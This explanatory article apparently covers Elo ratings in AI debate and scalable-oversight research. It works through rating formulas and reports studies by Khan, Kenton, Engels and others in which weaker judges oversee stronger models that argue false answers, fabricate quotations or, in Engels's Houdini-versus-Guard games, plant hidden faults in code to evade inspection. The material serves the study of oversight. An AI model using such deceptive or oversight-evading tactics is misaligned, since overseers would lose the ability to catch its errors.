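# Elo ratings for overseers and the systems they oversee in debate and oversight games

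## The games, the roles and the rating formula

An Elo rating measures a player's strength in a two-sided game. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised the system for chess, and other sports adopted it. Since 2024, AI safety researchers have used it to rate language models, the text-writing systems behind chatbots. In their games, one model (the overseen) argues for an answer or tries to hide something, and another model or sometimes a person (the overseer) has to judge it or catch it.

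Developers train models with the help of human overseers, who grade or compare a model's answers. Training then pushes the model towards the answers the overseers preferred, which works as long as they can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) expect models to become more expert than the people judging them, so that non-experts will have to oversee experts. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) use the common term "scalable oversight" for training methods in which AI helps people give accurate feedback to systems more capable than they are. In experiments, a weaker model often stands in for the person because it is cheaper and faster.

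Mathematics may be close to what Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, call a "post-comprehension regime", in which people can no longer write hard enough questions or confirm whole answers. In their method, rival models look for errors in an answer, and the checker rules only on each specific complaint. Someone who cannot certify a fifty-page proof may still be able to decide whether one alleged gap in it is real. A valid complaint shows that the answer is wrong, but an answer may still be wrong if the rival models find no valid complaint.

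An overseer's strength means little apart from the strength of the system it checks. A judge that sees through one debater may be fooled by a better one, so "this judge is right 80% of the time" is incomplete unless it specifies the debater. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) want to estimate the probability that oversight fails, given the strengths of both sides. They want a figure comparable to those in American safety standards, which set a fatality rate below 10^-5 per hour for aircraft and a core-damage frequency below 10^-4 per year for nuclear reactors. They use ratings to get from game results to that probability.

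### Debate, consultancy and the guarding game

In debate, two models argue for opposing answers to the same question, and a less informed judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018, hoping that an opponent with an incentive to expose errors would show a weak judge flaws the judge would never have found alone. In Khan and colleagues' version, the debaters write simultaneously in each of three rounds and can see what both sides wrote in earlier rounds. Khan and colleagues weaken the judge by hiding the story under discussion, while Kenton and colleagues also use judges that are less capable models than the debaters.

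In consultancy, one model, the consultant, argues without an opponent for an answer the experimenters pick, and the judge may question it before deciding. The experimenters run each question twice, once with the consultant arguing for the right answer and once for the wrong one, so the judge has no prior reason to trust it. Kenton and colleagues treat this as a stand-in for the worst case of human feedback, in which the person grading cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. They also run "open" versions of consultancy and debate, in which the consultant, or one of the debaters, argues for the answer it would itself choose. Consultancy is mainly a baseline for measuring what the second debater contributes.

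Engels and colleagues describe the games more generally. One player, Houdini, tries to thwart oversight, and the other, the Guard, tries to prevent that. Each game has one winner. For example, Houdini could be a model that plants a hidden fault in a program, and the Guard a model that inspects the program. Debate, one of the four games they study, also fits this description, with the debaters as Houdinis and the judge as the Guard.

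"Elo ratings in debate" can measure different things, depending on the judge's role. When Khan and colleagues rate debaters, the players are the two debaters, and a debater wins when the judge picks its answer. Engels and colleagues rate the same kind of debate but treat the judge as a player, who wins by picking the right answer.

Researchers rate debaters using cross-play, in which different models debate each other. Self-play, in which a model debates a copy of itself, cannot show which debater is stronger because both sides have the same strength. Researchers can instead use these evenly matched debates to measure the judge's accuracy, which is how often the judge reaches the right answer.

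### From a rating gap to a win rate

The formula that connects ratings to results is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_opponent − E_player) / 400))

where p is the probability that the player wins and each E is a rating. Only the gap enters.

| Player's lead, in points | Probability of winning | Odds of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |

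Each 400-point advantage in rating multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, and each 100-point advantage multiplies them by about 1.8. An overseer that trails by 400 points therefore wins 9% of its games, and one that trails by 800 wins 1%. The 10 and the 400 are conventions from chess, and other choices would stretch or shrink the scale without changing any prediction.

Statisticians know the formula as the Bradley–Terry model. Each player has a positive strength s, and player i beats player j with probability s_i / (s_i + s_j). A player of strength 10 beats a player of strength 1 in ten games out of eleven, which is the 91% in the table. The Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the model to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1928 with chess in mind. Ralph Bradley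 and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Chess federations adjust a player's rating after each event because people improve and decline. Researchers generally treat a language model as fixed during a study, so they collect all the results first and fit all the ratings together.

One justification Hamilton and colleagues discuss for this formula is that it makes odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A should beat C at 6 to 1. This is a simple way to make strength consistent across opponents, though real players need not follow the rule. The main alternative, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, replaces the logistic curve with one from the normal distribution, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two usually give very similar fits.

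The similarity may not hold for gaps much wider than any in the data. Suppose both curves give a player with a 200-point lead a 76% chance of winning. For an overseer that trails by 800 points, Bradley–Terry then gives a 1% chance of success and the normal curve about 0.2%. Estimating an overseer's odds against a much stronger system involves gaps in this range.

### A fit worked by hand

Suppose two overseers, A and B, each play many games against two deceivers, X and Y. The overseers win at these rates:

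| | Against deceiver X | Against deceiver Y |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer A | 64% | 36% |
| Overseer B | 85% | 64% |

Take A against X. The odds are 64 to 36, or 1.78. The base-10 logarithm of 1.78 (the "log-odds") is 0.25, and 400 times 0.25 is 100, so A leads X by 100 points. The same steps turn 36% into −100, 85% into roughly 300, and B's 64% into 100. Writing each player's letter for its rating:

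- A − X = 100
- A − Y = −100
- B − X = 300
- B − Y = 100

If X is 0, then A is 100 and B is 300. Y must be 200, because A trails it by 100. These values come from three of the four equations, and they also satisfy the fourth, because 300 − 200 = 100.

A and B never play each other, but their games with X imply that B is rated 200 points above A, and their games with Y imply the same gap. In a table this small, the model could have failed only if these two estimates had differed.

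Real win rates rarely fit a single set of ratings exactly. If B beats Y in 76% of games instead of 64%, B's lead over A is still 200 points when X is the opponent but 300 when Y is, and no set of four ratings reproduces all four win rates. A computer then searches for the ratings whose predictions come closest. Khan and colleagues minimise the error in the predicted win rates, while Engels and colleagues minimise cross-entropy, which heavily penalises ratings that give a low probability to something that happened often. For the altered table, with equally many games in each cell, minimising cross-entropy gives ratings of 0 for X, 81 for A, 162 for Y and 339 for B. B's lead over A is then 258 points, between the two conflicting values. The predicted win rates are 61% for A against X, 39% for A against Y, 88% for B against X and 73% for B against Y, each about two and a half percentage points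 off.

The fit still matches each player's average exactly, as Bradley–Terry fits do in general, so A wins half its games in both the data and the fit. Hamilton and colleagues explain that, once the schedule of games is known, the fit uses only each player's total number of wins to estimate strength. If a deceiver is especially good at fooling B, that affects its rating only through its total wins.

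If B caught both deceivers every time, its odds would be infinite, and raising its rating would always improve the fit. The ratings can be finite only if, for every way of splitting the players into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Winning every game against X alone is not a problem for B's rating as long as B sometimes loses to Y. Ragain, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2018), in *Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes shrinkage*, point out that this condition also matters for error bars. Analysts often estimate uncertainty by redrawing the games at random and fitting again. If only a few results connect two groups of players, some redraws will miss those results and have no finite solution.

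### The free constant

Setting X to 0 was arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to all four ratings would leave every gap, and therefore every prediction, unchanged. The games determine only the differences between ratings, so whoever publishes the ratings has to fix the constant by convention. Khan and colleagues set the rating of one debater, Anthropic's Claude 2.1, to 0. *Ludometrics* (2018), a work on measuring luck in games, makes the ratings sum to zero, which would change the first example to −150 for X, −50 for A, 50 for Y and 150 for B.

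Overseers and deceivers share one such constant for the whole game. Adding 1,000 to the ratings of the overseers alone would make them look unbeatable.

A second game has its own constant, unrelated to the first game's, so an overseer rated 300 at inspecting code and 250 at judging debates is not necessarily better at code. A 200-point lead means a 76% win rate in any game, but the difference in skill it reflects depends on the rules. If a coin toss decided half of all games between B and X, B's win rate would drop from 85% to 67.5% and its lead from 300 points to 127, even though neither player's skill had changed.

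Engels and colleagues remark that a debate judge who picks a side at random succeeds half the time, whereas random players in their other games almost never win. A rating point in debate differs in size from one in code inspection, so averaging ratings across the two games would be a mistake.

### Ability minus difficulty

In the worked example, overseers met only deceivers. School examinations have the same structure, since students are matched only with questions, and a wrong answer counts as a win for the question. The standard model for this case is the Rasch model, in which the log-odds of a correct answer equal the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. For oversight, the overseer's rating is the ability and the deceiver's rating is the difficulty. Ragain and colleagues describe the Rasch model as Bradley–Terry with the players in two separate groups and games only between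 the groups, and they mention attack against defence in sport as another instance.

Overseer B's 200-point lead over overseer A means that B's odds of success against any given deceiver are 3.2 times A's. The lead does not predict the result of a match between them, because overseers do not play each other.

Requiring a comparison between two overseers to hold against "any given deceiver" is a strong condition. Rasch held that proper measurement requires a comparison between two students not to depend on which questions they answered, and an examiner can enforce this by removing questions that strong students miss and weak students get right. Evaluators can't remove a deceiver on those grounds, because if some model fools good overseers more easily than poor ones, that pattern is part of the danger, and the ratings will obscure it.

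Critics of the Rasch model have long complained that it doesn't account for guessing. Its predicted success rate approaches zero as questions get harder, but a student who guesses on a multiple-choice test still gets some right. Similarly, the blind judge in debate wins half its games against both weak and strong debaters, and Elo ratings can reproduce this only if all the debaters have the same rating.

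### One model, two ratings

Engels and colleagues run each language model both as the overseer, called Guard, and as the system being overseen, called Houdini. They record how often each Guard defeats each Houdini and fit two ratings per model, one for each role. The fit treats the two ratings as if they belonged to unrelated players. Ten models give 100 pairings and 20 ratings. Only differences between ratings affect the predicted results, so one rating can be fixed arbitrarily and the data determine the other 19. Marro and colleagues also give each model two ratings, one for answering questions and one for setting questions that others fail and spotting the errors in their answers. Their formula adds a term for each question, so that a model does not get full credit for writing one unusually hard question.

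In the first example, A and X could be the same model, and B and Y a stronger one. The weaker model would then have 100 points as overseer and 0 as deceiver, and the stronger would have 300 and 200. Each model catches itself 64% of the time, so the rules favour the overseer by 100 points when capability is equal. Easier rules for deceivers would shift that gap for both models, so the gap doesn't show that either is better at catching than at deceiving in general. The case that matters for safety is the weaker model overseeing the stronger one, which it catches 36% of the time.

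In this example, one rating per model and a fixed bonus for playing overseer would have been enough, because the stronger model is 200 points ahead in both roles. Chess analysts allow for the advantage of the white pieces in much the same way. If the stronger model were instead 350 points ahead as a deceiver and still 200 ahead as an overseer, no fixed bonus would reproduce the results. The weaker model would still catch itself in 64% of games, but the stronger one would catch itself in only 43%, and the weaker model's chance of catching the stronger one would fall from 36% to 19%.

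## Debater ratings in the 2024 reading-comprehension tournament

Researchers now rate AI debaters with a method that dates from a tournament Khan and colleagues ran in December 2023 and published in February 2024. Each model again gets two ratings, but here one is for debates in which it defends the right answer and the other is for debates in which it defends the wrong one. With these ratings, Khan and colleagues could test whether better debaters make a judge more or less accurate.

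In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) had already given Elo ratings to versions of Claude 2 in a round-robin, where every debater meets every other, and had plotted honest and dishonest debaters separately. Each debater wrote one opening argument without seeing the opponent's. Training raised the debaters' ratings, but Radhakrishnan saw no strong link between a debater's rating and the judge's accuracy. Khan and colleagues did find a link, using three rounds of argument and debaters built from four different models.

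Later studies reuse the design with changes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) returns to the full round-robin and has each side argue both positions. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) compares a rating that rewards a debater for winning with one that rewards a pair of debaters for leading the judge to the right answer.

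### A story the judge cannot read

The questions come from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Khan and colleagues use its science-fiction stories so that judges cannot rely on real-world knowledge. To select questions that are hard but clear, they keep only those that every reader with unlimited time answered correctly and fewer than half of the readers with 45 seconds did. They keep two of the four answers to each question, the right one and the most tempting wrong one.

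Both debaters have the story, but the judge has only the question, the two answers and the transcript. A simple program compares each quotation in the transcript with the story and marks it as verified if the words match, and the judge is instructed to trust only verified quotations. Without this tool, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which its answer was right.

One question asks who Teena is and what role she plays. In both answers she is Eddie's friend and neighbour and hikes with him. In the right answer they look for radioactive ore, find none and have lunch, whereas in the wrong one he teaches her about isotopes on the hike. The debater with the wrong answer quotes Eddie explaining isotopes at length. Its opponent replies that he explains them at dinner, after the hike, and quotes Teena's mother asking him to. Khan and colleagues remark that a single consultant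 could easily have found convincing quotations for either answer.

The tournament limits each argument to 150 words because model judges favour longer arguments. In a side experiment, debaters told to write 200 or 300 words earned higher ratings than debaters told to write 100. Ratings measure whatever the judge rewards, so without the limit they would partly reflect length. Model judges also favour answers in a particular position, so the judge reads every transcript twice, with the order of the two sides swapped.

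### Twenty debaters from four models

The tournament includes seven versions of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, seven of Claude 2.1, five of GPT-3.5-Turbo and one of Claude 1.3, all released in 2023. The versions differ in how much effort goes into choosing or revising an argument before the judge sees it.

With best-of-N, the debater writes N candidate arguments each round. A scoring model without access to the story reads each candidate next to a dummy reply ("My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong") and estimates the probability that the candidate's side is right. The candidate with the highest probability goes into the transcript. N ranges from 1 (the plain model) to 32. In critique-and-refinement, a critic with access to the story writes several criticisms of a draft, a scoring model picks the most helpful one, and the debater rewrites its argument.

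GPT-4-Turbo is both the scoring model and the judge, so best-of-N selects the arguments the judge finds most persuasive, without any information about which answer is right. Radhakrishnan had used the same method to approximate training a debater on the judge's verdicts, which takes far more compute. When Khan and colleagues replaced the scoring model with GPT-4-Base, an earlier stage of GPT-4 without chat training, accuracy rose less clearly with debater skill, because arguments that one model rates highly do not always persuade another.

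### Forty pairings out of 190

Khan and colleagues ran a Swiss tournament among 20 debaters, using a chess format that pairs players with similar results so far. It took 40 pairings, compared with the 190 needed for a round-robin. They started from a rough ranking based on smaller trials. In each round, a program sorted the debaters by points and paired each with the nearest one it had not yet faced. Each pair debated 291 questions, then swapped answers and debated them all again. The debater with more wins across both passes got a point. A Swiss tournament with 20 players usually runs for five rounds, but the researchers stopped after four because they thought the ratings were already representative and a fifth round was not worth the cost.

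Points serve only to choose opponents. The ratings come from the win rates, of which there are 80, since each of the 40 pairings has two passes. A computer searches for the ratings that minimise

Cost = Σ (predicted win rate − observed win rate)²

where the sum runs over the matches. Under this rule a miss of five percentage points costs the same in an even match as in a lopsided one. Cross-entropy, the alternative that Engels and colleagues use, would weigh a small miss about twice as heavily in the tournament's most lopsided match, which ended 86.5% to 13.5%, as in an even one. The choice seems to matter little here. Khan and colleagues also fitted TrueSkill, a Bayesian rating system, and got the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two sets of ratings under the GPT-4-Turbo judge. TrueSkill also gives each player a single strength, though, so the agreement can't tell us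 whether a single strength is enough.

A better check is to compare the ends of a chain. Debaters mostly meet their neighbours in the ranking, so the gap between distant debaters depends on adding up the gaps between. The published win rates contain a chain that closes on itself:

| Match | First debater's win rate | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 against plain GPT-3.5-Turbo | 77.4% | 214 |
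| Plain Claude 2.1 against GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 | 57.7% | 54 |
| Plain GPT-4-Turbo against plain Claude 2.1 | 58.2% | 57 |
| Plain GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 2.1 with 16 critiques | 55.0% | 35 |

Adding the first three leads and subtracting the fourth puts Claude 2.1 with critiques 290 points above plain GPT-3.5-Turbo, which implies a win rate of 84%. Claude won 86.5% of their actual debates. Each win rate comes from 582 debates and has a standard error of up to two percentage points, so a gap of this size is unsurprising after four links. For this judge and these debaters, the assumption that odds multiply along a chain holds reasonably well.

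### Ratings with and without the answer key

The debaters swap answers because some answers are easier to defend than others. Suppose two debaters are equally good and the right answer wins 75% of the time. A debater that always defended the right answer would win 75% of its debates and appear 191 Elo points stronger than its opponent. It would win only 25% after the swap, so its average would be 50%, which is correct for two equally good debaters.

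The aggregate ratings are the numbers that, put into the rating formula, come closest to the win rates averaged over the two passes, for all pairings at once. For the other two ratings, Khan and colleagues sort the debates by who held the right answer. Let w_C be debater 1's win rate when it holds the right answers and debater 2 the wrong ones. Debater 1's correct rating C_1 and debater 2's incorrect rating I_2 then satisfy

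w_C = 1 / (1 + 10^((I_2 − C_1) / 400))

This treats 20 debaters as 40 players, 20 who always defend the truth and 20 who always defend a falsehood, with games only between the two groups.

| Measure | Needs the right answers? |
|---|---|
| Win rate, averaged over both passes | No |
| Aggregate rating | No |
| Correct and incorrect ratings | Yes |
| Judge accuracy | Yes |

The first two rows illustrate the purpose of the method. A developer could compute an aggregate rating even on questions whose answers nobody can check, and train or select debaters to raise it. Researchers need an answer key to test whether doing so would also raise accuracy.

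Khan and colleagues advise other researchers to tune debaters for rating even when an answer key is available, because models trained to be honest often concede when they hold the wrong answer. Suppose one of the two equal debaters in the earlier example starts to concede every wrong answer. When two copies of it debate, the judge is right 100% of the time. This is useless as oversight because it works only while the model knows the truth and volunteers it. Against the other debater, the conceding model still wins 75% of its debates with right answers but none with wrong ones. Its average win rate drops to 37.5%, which puts it 89 Elo points behind. Tuning for judge accuracy would therefore favor the conceding model despite its lower aggregate rating.

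Gaps between debaters are smaller in aggregate ratings than in separate ratings for correct and incorrect answers. Suppose the right answer is worth 196 points to each of two debaters, and the better one leads by 100 points on both its correct and its incorrect rating. It wins 85% of its debates with right answers and 37% with wrong ones. Its average win rate is about 61%, which corresponds to an aggregate lead of only about 75 points. Pooling the two kinds of debate shrinks the gap because the results then depend partly on which debater was given the right answer, which adds chance to the outcome.

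### The advantage of holding the right answer

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32 finished first and plain GPT-3.5-Turbo finished last. The underlying model was the best predictor of a debater's rating, but best-of-N selection could make up some of the difference. Claude 2.1 with best-of-16 came fourth, ahead of plain GPT-4-Turbo in eleventh. Critique-and-refinement helped less than best-of-N for the same number of model calls. GPT-4-Turbo's gains levelled off after best-of-16.

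Khan and colleagues found that models earn higher ratings when they defend the right answer than when they defend the wrong one, and that this gap is larger for debaters with higher aggregate ratings.

The important finding is that the advantage grew, which was not guaranteed. If a better technique raised both of a debater's ratings by 100 points, its aggregate rating would rise but its advantage would stay the same. Best-of-N could even have reduced the advantage, since it picks whichever argument the scoring model rates most convincing, true or false, and the dishonest side presumably needs that selection more, but on these stories it helped the honest side more.

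The likely reason is that stronger debaters gave better evidence. They used longer quotations, more of which were verified, and fabricated fewer. Accuracy rose when Khan and colleagues let debaters quote but not argue, and fell when they let them argue but not quote. They also found that the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly in 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong. Often the debater failed to use a passage in the story that would have settled the question. A more skilled debater finds such passages more often, while a debater with the wrong answer is limited to what the story contains.

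Rebuttal may improve judges' accuracy less than one would expect from the Teena example. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged clearly worse after the second. Most of the benefit may come from seeing the best quotations for both answers side by side, though the experiment was not designed to separate this effect from that of rebuttal.

### What the accuracy plot adds

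Khan and colleagues then had each of the 20 debaters argue against a copy of itself on 400 questions from a different part of QuALITY, and recorded how often the judge was right. The judge's accuracy correlated strongly with the debaters' aggregate ratings from the tournament. They take this result, which gives their paper its title, as a sign that training models to win debates may lead to more truthful outcomes.

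Their equations already imply much of it. The following step is an inference from those equations and does not appear in the paper. When a model debates its own copy, one copy has the model's correct rating C and the other has its incorrect rating I. The copy with the right answer wins exactly when the judge is right. So the formula for w_C becomes a formula for accuracy:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^((I − C) / 400))

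Under the rating model, self-play accuracy and the advantage measure the same thing in different units. An advantage of zero corresponds to 50% accuracy. Khan and colleagues report 75.6% accuracy for GPT-4-Turbo debaters with best-of-16, which corresponds to odds of 3.1 to 1, or an advantage of about 196 points.

No debater meets itself in the tournament, so C − I has to be inferred from matches between different debaters. Suppose A, with right answers, beats B at odds of 3 to 1, and a third debater D, also with right answers, beats A and B equally often. Then A and B are equally strong with wrong answers, so A should also beat its own copy at 3 to 1, which means an accuracy of 75%. Without D, the matches between A and B would fix only the gaps between each debater's correct rating and the other's incorrect rating, not C − I for either. The tournament allows this kind of three-way comparison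 because the best-of-8, best-of-16 and best-of-32 versions of GPT-4-Turbo all played one another.

If the advantage grows with the aggregate rating in the tournament, and the rating model is sound, then self-play accuracy must grow with the rating too. The accuracy plot could still have come out differently, because the advantage might have been peculiar to the 291 tournament questions, or ratings from matches between different models might have failed to predict matches between copies of the same model. Neither problem was bad enough to spoil the correlation. But the plot is largely a test of the rating model on new questions, so the growing advantage and the rising accuracy are much the same evidence that persuasion favours truth, rather than two independent reasons to believe it.

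The hope that even stronger debaters will bring even higher accuracy also depends on C continuing to rise faster than I, which the formula doesn't predict.

### Consultants and human judges

Khan and colleagues compare debate with consultancy, using GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 in both:

| What the judge has | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
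| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A GPT-4-Turbo judge that reads the whole story scores 92.5%. Debate therefore closes much of the gap between a judge with no help and one with full information, but consultancy closes very little of it when the judge is a model.

The human figures for debate and consultancy come from 21 paid judges, who made 953 judgements on 47 questions. The 60% for judges who saw only the question and answers comes from a separate experiment, with 480 judgements on 24 questions. Humans were also better than models at knowing when they might be wrong. In debates where human judges only read a finished transcript, 65% of verdicts had at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were correct. Under the accuracy formula, human judges' 88% accuracy in debates corresponds to an advantage of about 346 points for the truth, compared with 196 for the model judge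 with the same kind of debater. The truth's advantage therefore depends on both the debater and the judge. Khan and colleagues also refitted the ratings with other model judges and tested lower-rated debaters with human judges, and both experiments bear on whether one rating per debater is enough.

In consultancy the trend runs the other way: as best-of-N makes consultants more persuasive, accuracy falls. A consultant has no opponent, so its skill is simply the share of cases in which the judge accepts its answer. Say the judge accepts right answers with frequency r and wrong answers with frequency f. The consultant argues each side equally often, so

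win rate = (r + f) / 2

accuracy = 1/2 + (r − f) / 2

A consultant that always succeeds has r = f = 100%, and the judge is then right exactly half the time. Khan and colleagues add this point, at 100% persuasion and 50% accuracy, to their plot before drawing the trend line. A consultant with a 90% win rate must have f of at least 80%, so accuracy cannot exceed 60%. Debate has no such limit. When two copies of one model debate, exactly one wins, so their average win rate is 50% however good they are, and the judge's accuracy can take any value.

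The contrast between a rising line for debate and a falling line for consultancy is therefore partly a result of how each game is scored, but partly a real finding. Well below the ceiling, accuracy falls only if f rises faster than r, and selection did help consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' training had already made them good at defending correct answers and poor at defending incorrect ones, so they had more room to improve at deception. In debate, the same kind of selection on the same models helped the honest side more, probably because there was an opponent with access to the story.

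### One dataset, one kind of gap

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the setting is narrow. All the results come from stories of a few thousand words, and it is unclear how debate would fare with a much larger body of evidence, such as the published literature on a scientific question. The debaters' only advantage over the judge is what they have read. A future system might instead reason better than its overseer, and then the overseer could have every relevant fact and still fail to follow the argument. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) places the study in a line of work where debate can beat consultancy because it reveals hidden evidence, a narrower benefit than helping weak judges in general.

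The researchers' earlier attempts without hidden evidence mostly failed. With GPT-4 as both debater and judge, debate was less accurate than the best non-debate method on all but one of ten standard question sets, the exception being TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. With GPT-4 as debater and the weaker Claude 2 as judge, the arguments did not make the judge more accurate than it was alone. The researchers blamed the judge's limited ability to weigh arguments and thought the experiment worth repeating with better models. They chose QuALITY after these failures, partly because a long story contains quotations that can support either side, which makes a model less likely to concede. The growing advantage was therefore found on a task where debate was already known to be workable.

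The debates also rely on quotations that the judge can check, which limits the method's scope. A dispute in mathematics or physics would need another form of evidence that a judge can trust, such as a simulation or experimental data, and knowledge a model absorbed in training is hard to cite.

The debaters' developers had also trained them towards honesty. The models were reluctant to argue for false answers, and careful prompting reduced their concessions without removing that reluctance. This reluctance could account for some of the truth's measured advantage, and if it grew with general capability, it would contribute to the trend in the ratings. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would suit deceptive models. A model that had learned to defend falsehoods as readily as truths might have the same aggregate rating as an honest one, but a higher incorrect rating and a smaller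 advantage.

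## Whether stronger debaters help judges on other tasks

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind rated debaters on mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge as well as on QuALITY. On the tasks other than QuALITY, debaters still had an advantage when arguing for the correct answer. But as debaters became more persuasive, that advantage did not clearly grow as it had on QuALITY, and the judge's accuracy rose less.

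Kenton and colleagues report separate ratings for two groups of tasks, which differ in what the judge can see. In the three "extractive" tasks, the debaters have a text that the judge lacks: a QuALITY story, a Wikipedia article, or an expert's explanation of the answer to a graduate-level science question. The five "closed" tasks have no hidden text, so a debater can outdo the judge only through knowledge or reasoning. These tasks cover school mathematics, exam questions, TruthfulQA, logic exercises with invented premises, and the same science questions without the explanation.

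### Five debaters and 512 debates

The five debaters are Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with best-of-4. Each writes one opening argument without seeing its opponent's, so the ratings don't measure skill at rebuttal. The researchers drew 512 pairings, with the same number from each dataset, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged them.

If 512 is the total, each of the ten possible pairs of debaters met about 51 times, compared with 582 times in Khan and colleagues' tournament. The win rate of an evenly matched pair then has a standard error of about seven percentage points, or roughly 50 rating points. Fitting separate ratings for correct and incorrect answers turns five debaters into ten players and spreads the same debates over 20 match-ups, leaving about ten extractive debates for each. A growing advantage for the truth would have to be large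 to be detected with so little data, so its absence here is only weak evidence against Khan and colleagues' finding.

Kenton and colleagues fit Elo ratings by maximising the likelihood of the results, or equivalently minimising cross-entropy, because they found that minimising squared error worked less well when there were few games. They compute error bars by resampling the data 500 times.

Their appendix also prints the rating formula with a divisor of 500, where chess and Khan and colleagues use 400. The same lead then implies a lower chance of winning:

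| Lead, in points | Win rate with divisor 400 | Win rate with divisor 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 61% |
| 200 | 76% | 72% |
| 400 | 91% | 86% |

A 100-point gap on this scale equals an 80-point gap on the usual one, so the truth's 196-point advantage with Khan and colleagues' model judge would be about 245 points here. The divisor of 500 may be a misprint, since the method otherwise follows theirs closely. The divisor doesn't change any ranking or accuracy figure, but it is another reason not to compare points across the two papers.

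### What the judge already knows

Kenton and colleagues found that every debater had a higher rating when arguing for correct answers than for incorrect ones, and that the truth was especially easy to defend on closed tasks. This advantage may have grown slightly with a debater's aggregate rating on extractive tasks, but there was no clear trend on closed tasks. The judge's accuracy rose with the debaters' ratings on extractive tasks, while on closed tasks both ratings and accuracy varied little between debaters. They suggest that the judge depends more on the debaters when they are its only source of information.

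On closed tasks, where the judge can see the whole question, the debaters' ratings also reflect the judge's own knowledge. Suppose a judge answers 80% of questions correctly without help, and the two debaters' arguments cancel out. The correct answer still wins 80% of the debates. On the usual Elo scale, each debater's rating when arguing for the correct answer is then 241 points higher than its rating when arguing for an incorrect one, although the arguments contributed nothing. A rating gap in favour of the correct answer is therefore evidence for debate only if it is larger than the gap the judge's knowledge would produce alone.

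Debate probably doesn't help Gemini 1.5 Pro judge closed tasks. In the study's main experiments, which used three rounds and best-of-4 debaters, it was less accurate on these tasks after reading a debate than when it answered the question directly. In Elo terms, debate reduced the correct answer's rating advantage.

Gemini 1.5 Pro is also an odd choice of judge for studying weak oversight, since none of the five debaters is more capable. Ratings from a weaker judge, Gemini 1.0 Pro, looked broadly similar, though Gemma 7B did relatively better. Both judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general capability would suggest, possibly because they favour models from their own family.

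Judges' mistakes help explain why extra debating skill helps them so little on closed tasks. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, 12 on logic exercises and 12 from TruthfulQA. In 11 of the 12 logic debates the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw in the opponent's argument. A better debater can do little to help a judge that overlooks a decisive objection already in the transcript. On QuALITY, by contrast, honest debaters often lost because they had chosen poor quotations, which a more skilled debater can avoid. Half of the TruthfulQA errors involved ambiguous questions that the dishonest debater had interpreted in its own favour.

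Gemini 1.5 Pro earned a higher rating with best-of-4 selection than without it, but the judge's accuracy did not rise significantly. Selection seems to have improved the arguments for both sides by similar amounts, so the advantage of arguing for the correct answer barely changed. Kenton and colleagues call the result a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, because best-of-N is meant to approximate training.

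However, their selection was weaker than Khan and colleagues', since it was from only four arguments. Stronger selection might have raised or lowered accuracy too.

### Arguing for a side the model would choose itself

Correct and incorrect ratings mix the effect of arguing for a true answer with the effect of arguing for an answer the debater would have given itself. Kenton and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, when asked directly, chose the right answer on 88% of extractive questions and 84% of closed ones, so a debater assigned the right answer was usually also defending its own choice. Debate should also help on questions the debaters get wrong if the truth wins because the evidence supports it, but it could reinforce their mistakes if models argue better for answers they would have given anyway.

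Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, looked at the second possibility with questions that have no agreed right answer, such as whether a scientist should keep working on an invention that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. They put 300 moral dilemmas and contested opinion questions to four models, repeated each question five times, and then paraphrased it. They took a model's most frequent answer as its "prior belief" and kept the 145 questions that all four models answered consistently.

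Every pair of models then debated each question for three rounds, with each model arguing both sides. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a less capable model, judged the debates. The researchers fitted the ratings the same way Khan and colleagues had. They also ran a sequential version, in which the second speaker in each round could read the first speaker's argument before replying.

| Debater | Rating, simultaneous debates | Rating, sequential debates |
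|---|---|---|
| o3 | 110.7 | 107.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.9 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | −35.3 | −59.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −88.3 | −53.8 |

Changing the format reversed the order of the bottom two. The judge also tended to favour whoever spoke second in the sequential debates.

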